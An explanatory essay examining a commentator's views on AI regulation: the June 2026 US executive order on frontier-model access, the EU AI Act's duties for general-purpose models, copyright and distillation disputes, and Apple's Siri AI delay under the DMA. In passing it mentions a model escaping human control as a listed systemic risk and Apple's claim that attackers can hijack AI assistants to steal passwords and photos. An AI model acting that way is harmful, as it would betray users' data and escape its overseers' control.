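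Disclosure had a different effect in a case Flora covered in 2025. Christopher Pelkey was killed in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, and at the gunman's sentencing his family played a video of an AI avatar of him. The avatar, reading words written by Pelkey's sister, introduced itself as an AI recreation and spoke of forgiveness. The judge said he loved it, then imposed ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had requested. The avatar may not have influenced the sentence, especially given its message, but the judge was clearly moved even though he knew it was artificial.

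The mother in Shandong would have learned the truth about her son from a similar notice. But the notice would not have answered Flora's objection to selling consolation to the bereaved, because that objection applies equally to customers who know what they are buying.

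## General-purpose models, American rules and the cost to innovation

### The American order of June 2026

Flora's remark that the bottleneck in Europe is on use comes from an episode mostly about the United States. The episode, released on 3 June 2026, responded to an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed the day before. In its Audible description, Flora called the contrast between a deregulated America and an over-regulated Europe a myth, and wrote that it was cracking because the American government was now asking companies for early access to their most advanced models.

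Flora accepted that national security was a real concern, especially if models can find software vulnerabilities and help attackers. But he asked who defines a "frontier" model, which unpublished tests they use, and who chooses the "trusted partners" mentioned in the order. He argued that voluntary access becomes a market obligation once trusted-partner status brings contracts and a competitive advantage.

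The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), confirms much of this. It gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

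Flora wrote that these 30 days come before public release, but in the order they come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early partly to help protect critical infrastructure. If those partners got the model three weeks before the public, the government could have first seen it about seven weeks before the public did.

The argument about a market obligation fits the order less well. The "trusted partner" label applies to those who receive models, so it would directly benefit a bank or security company with early access rather than the developer that cooperated. The order also doesn't tie cooperation to government contracts, and it rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Developers could still face informal pressure. The order calls for agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities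 get access to covered models where appropriate, and a developer that wants those customers has a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

The law firm Ropes & Gray came close to Flora's view in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which called the framework voluntary in form but stressed how much institutional machinery the order creates. Others saw more continuity with Trump's earlier policy. Startmag's *Why Big Tech Praises Trump's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* said the White House was "not exactly" giving up on deregulation.

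The order's history supports Startmag. Trump dropped an earlier version hours before he was due to sign it (Easterly, 2026, *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*) and said it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development (Koonin, 2026, *The White House Unblocks AI Development*). That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

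Events later that month are better evidence for Flora's suspicion of the word "voluntary". In *Anthropic*, the Italian podcast AI RADAR reported that the US Commerce Department had forced the worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Early users of Mythos may have kept their access, according to a headline listed with Intelligent Machines' *It's No Melania* (2026). Podcast notes are weak evidence for these details. The June order gives the department no power to shut down models, so any legal authority must have come from elsewhere. Still, a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

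New York and California have also passed laws on frontier models. California's September 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Flora's description of Europe needs a larger correction. The AI Act's bans and high-risk rules depend mainly on use, but the Act also places duties on general-purpose models themselves, however people later use them. According to Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, legislators originally planned to regulate risky uses and leave the technology alone. They added a separate set of rules after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has so many uses that they could not easily classify it by any one of them.

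All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must document how they built and tested the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for this documentation. Providers must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

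Systemic risk means large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The European Commission's examples are chemical or biological attacks, large cyberattacks, a model escaping human control, and the manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training text (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the presumption would apply.

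Capacci and colleagues objected that a numerical threshold departs from the logic of the rest of the Act. They argued that a very large language model may be harmless if it is intended only to make suggestions in ordinary language, and that numerical limits may slow the technology down. The threshold is a crude measure, since five trillion extra tokens don't suddenly make a model dangerous. But models above it aren't banned, and a provider can ask the Commission to lift the presumption if its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. And a provider's intended use is a weak guide to the danger of a model that thousands of other companies can adapt.

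A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider must also test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it behave badly, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against theft or attack. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated content.

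Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, the Commission can restrict the model or order it off the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same maximum as under Article 50.

### How far the contrast holds

| | US order of June 2026 | AI Act rules for models with systemic risk |
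|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under the rules | A classified test of cyber capabilities | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision |
| Risks in view | Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological attacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation |
| Before release | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Compulsory notification, testing and risk reduction |
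| If the developer refuses | No penalty in the order | Fines and possible removal from the EU market |

Flora's contrast holds for a company that sells or uses a CV-ranking tool, because its duties in Europe depend on what the tool does. It doesn't hold for the developer of the underlying model, which faces rules on the model itself in both Europe and the United States. Europe's rules are stricter on paper because they are compulsory. Flora may have covered the developer's duties in the episode, but "the bottleneck is on use" is misleading as a summary of the whole Act.

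His points about secrecy and power are stronger. A developer can count its training operations to know whether the European presumption applies. It can't check itself against a classified American test, although agencies may share their assessments with it. The AI Act also gives no intelligence agency a role like the NSA's, and it excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American method does have the advantage of measuring a dangerous ability directly, while the number of training operations is only a rough sign of one.

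### Copyright and copied models

In early 2025 Flora devoted episodes to two disputes about what AI companies may use for training. One was OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on the output of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, trains one model to imitate a strong model's answers to many questions. The other dispute concerned letters that OpenAI and Google sent to the White House in March 2025, asking for rules that would let them keep training on copyrighted works without permission. OpenAI warned that America could otherwise lose the AI race to China.

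Flora's conclusions about these disputes are unknown, and no comparison of the disputes with the AI Act can be traced to him. The Act is relevant to both, but more so to the letters.

OpenAI and Google relied on fair use, an American doctrine under which courts allow some copying without a licence. EU copyright law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. A newspaper can reserve it with a machine-readable notice on its website. The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for finding and respecting such notices. In its letter, OpenAI criticised these opt-outs for making access to data less predictable.

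The Act's recitals extend this duty to models trained outside the EU, so that a developer can't gain an advantage by training where copyright rules are looser. But recitals aren't binding, and copyright law normally applies country by country, so a provider could contest the point. The training summary may help the newspaper find out whether a developer used its articles, but for material collected from websites, the Commission's template generally asks for the top 10% of domains by amount of content, not for every page or work.

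OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its output. Distillation that breaks those terms doesn't necessarily infringe copyright, and it is doubtful whether a machine's answers have copyright protection at all. The AI Act doesn't prohibit distillation, but the Commission's template has a provider state whether it trained on material generated by other models and, if those models are on the market, name them. An honest answer could settle an accusation like OpenAI's. But DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, and models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

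### Siri and the Digital Markets Act

A week after the episode on Trump's order, Flora returned to the idea that European rules keep technology away from Europeans. Apple had announced that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software releases. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.

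In the title of his 10 June 2026 episode, Flora described Apple's excuses as stinking of farce. He argued in the episode's description that Apple had presented a choice about products and compliance as a political ban. His evidence was that the same features were available on Macs, which in his view ruled out an unavoidable technical limit and pointed to a selective decision.

Apple had set out its case two days earlier in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Apple said that, under the Commission's reading of the DMA, it would have to give competing assistants the same deep access to a phone as Siri, letting them read and send messages, make purchases and control other apps without the user's continuous oversight. It pointed to research showing that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent,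 through which other assistants would get these abilities safely. The Commission rejected its plan to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). He said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards and had asked for an exemption instead. Flora cited Regnier's point that the DMA doesn't forbid anyone from launching a product but requires interoperability (competitors' products must be able to work with Apple's).

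The Mac evidence is weaker than Flora made it sound. It shows that Siri AI works in Europe and that no law bans it outright. But the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA and not the Mac's, so a company worried only about the DMA would make the same distinction. Apple could still have met the Commission's conditions or delayed the launch until its intermediary was ready. Whether its decision was reasonable depends on how dangerous the required access would be and whether a safer form was available sooner. The DMA lets Apple take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, but Apple and the Commission disagree about what that allows.

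Flora's point about framing has some support. In *Still no Siri AI for EU, despite Tim Cook's efforts*, Elmer-DeWitt quotes a Financial Times report that EU officials received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused Brussels of denying them the technology.

None of this is direct evidence about the AI Act. The Mac launch even suggests that the Act wasn't the obstacle, because the duties it imposes don't change when someone uses an assistant on a laptop instead of a phone.

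### Whether the Act holds back European AI

Giuliano Noci, a professor at the Politecnico di Milano, made a broad case against European regulation in *Se l'innovazione in Europa soffoca tra i regolamenti* (2025). He wrote that Americans build engines while Europeans write the highway code, and he described a bubble in each economy. He called the American bubble financial, because the largest US technology companies had spent $560 billion on AI since 2024 and earned $35 billion from it. He argued that a "regulation bubble" had prevented Europe from producing its own technology giants and now also threatened to suffocate applications of AI.

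Noci gave figures for the American bubble but none for the European one. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants before the GDPR applied in 2018, so neither the GDPR nor the AI Act can explain why Europe did not produce similar companies in that generation. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when he wrote in October 2025. Companies may invest less because they expect a law to be expensive, which would be a real loss, but Noci offered no evidence of how often this happens.

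Capacci and colleagues, writing for the Osservatorio CPI, a public-finance research centre at the Catholic University in Milan, accepted that AI needs some regulation but found the text agreed in February 2024 long, tortuous and very hard to interpret. It ran to 88,610 words, three times the length of the EU's general product safety regulation. They doubted that a provider could document all of a system's possible interactions with outside AI systems. They also joked about the Act classing everything listed in Annex III as high-risk and then making exceptions.

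Their main worry was the number of authorities. The Act creates four bodies at European level and requires at least two kinds of authority in each country, with staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Capacci and colleagues predicted that this would take hundreds of experts and the new authorities would clash with existing ones and overload companies with demands. They asked who would be responsible for checking a self-driving car once it was on the road.

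Word counts are a poor measure of cost, since most companies need only a small part of the Act. Capacci and colleagues also wrote that high-risk systems would need specific authorisation. This overstates the burden, because many providers assess their own systems. But they were right to doubt that the administration would be ready, as the 2026 postponement confirmed.

The Commission responds that the Act can help companies, because customers may buy more AI if they trust it and because one European law spares a start-up from dealing with 27 national ones. Both effects are plausible, but the Commission gives no measurement of either. The rules for general-purpose models also apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, so they burden American and Chinese developers as well as European ones.

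Another reply is that Europe is behind for other reasons. On 28 June 2026, La Repubblica published an article headlined *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe is chasing the US and China, it isn't the AI Act's fault"). A news aggregator tags it with the name of Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, so it probably gives his view, though an editor may have written the headline.

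Capacci and colleagues themselves supply some of the evidence for this reply, noting that Europe has very few AI companies and too little cloud computing, cybersecurity and chip production. Those shortages existed before the Act, and repealing it wouldn't remove them. But the Act could make them harder to overcome if a small company has to spend money on lawyers that it would otherwise spend on computing.

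### Flora on the cost of regulation

Flora is not known to have criticised or defended the AI Act's costs for companies in any dated statement since the 2021 proposal. In 2024 he asked parliament for regular checks on AI without discussing what they would cost. On 26 May 2026 he compared the language of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and society to that of the AI Act and other EU digital laws, and called the Vatican's strategy regulatory soft power. Those remarks are about influence and don't show whether he thinks the rules are too expensive.

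In an episode of 14 May 2026, Flora discussed a €12.5 million fine that the Italian privacy authority had imposed on Poste Italiane and its payments company over an anti-fraud system that checked which apps customers had on their phones. Poste argued that EU payments law obliged it to protect customers. The authority replied that a legitimate aim doesn't justify every means. Flora wrote that, if this reasoning survives the appeals, citing security will no longer be enough to justify such controls, and companies will have to redesign them more rigorously. He presented the extra work as a lesson for other banks and didn't complain about the expense.

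Poste and Apple both said that European law had left them little choice, and Flora was sceptical both times. This puts him closer to Benifei than to Noci on whom to blame when a company cites regulation. His scepticism doesn't show that he thinks companies can afford to comply with the AI Act, because the Poste case was about privacy and payments and the Apple case was about competition. If he discussed the Act's costs directly, it was most likely in his interview with Benifei in November 2025, days after the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules.
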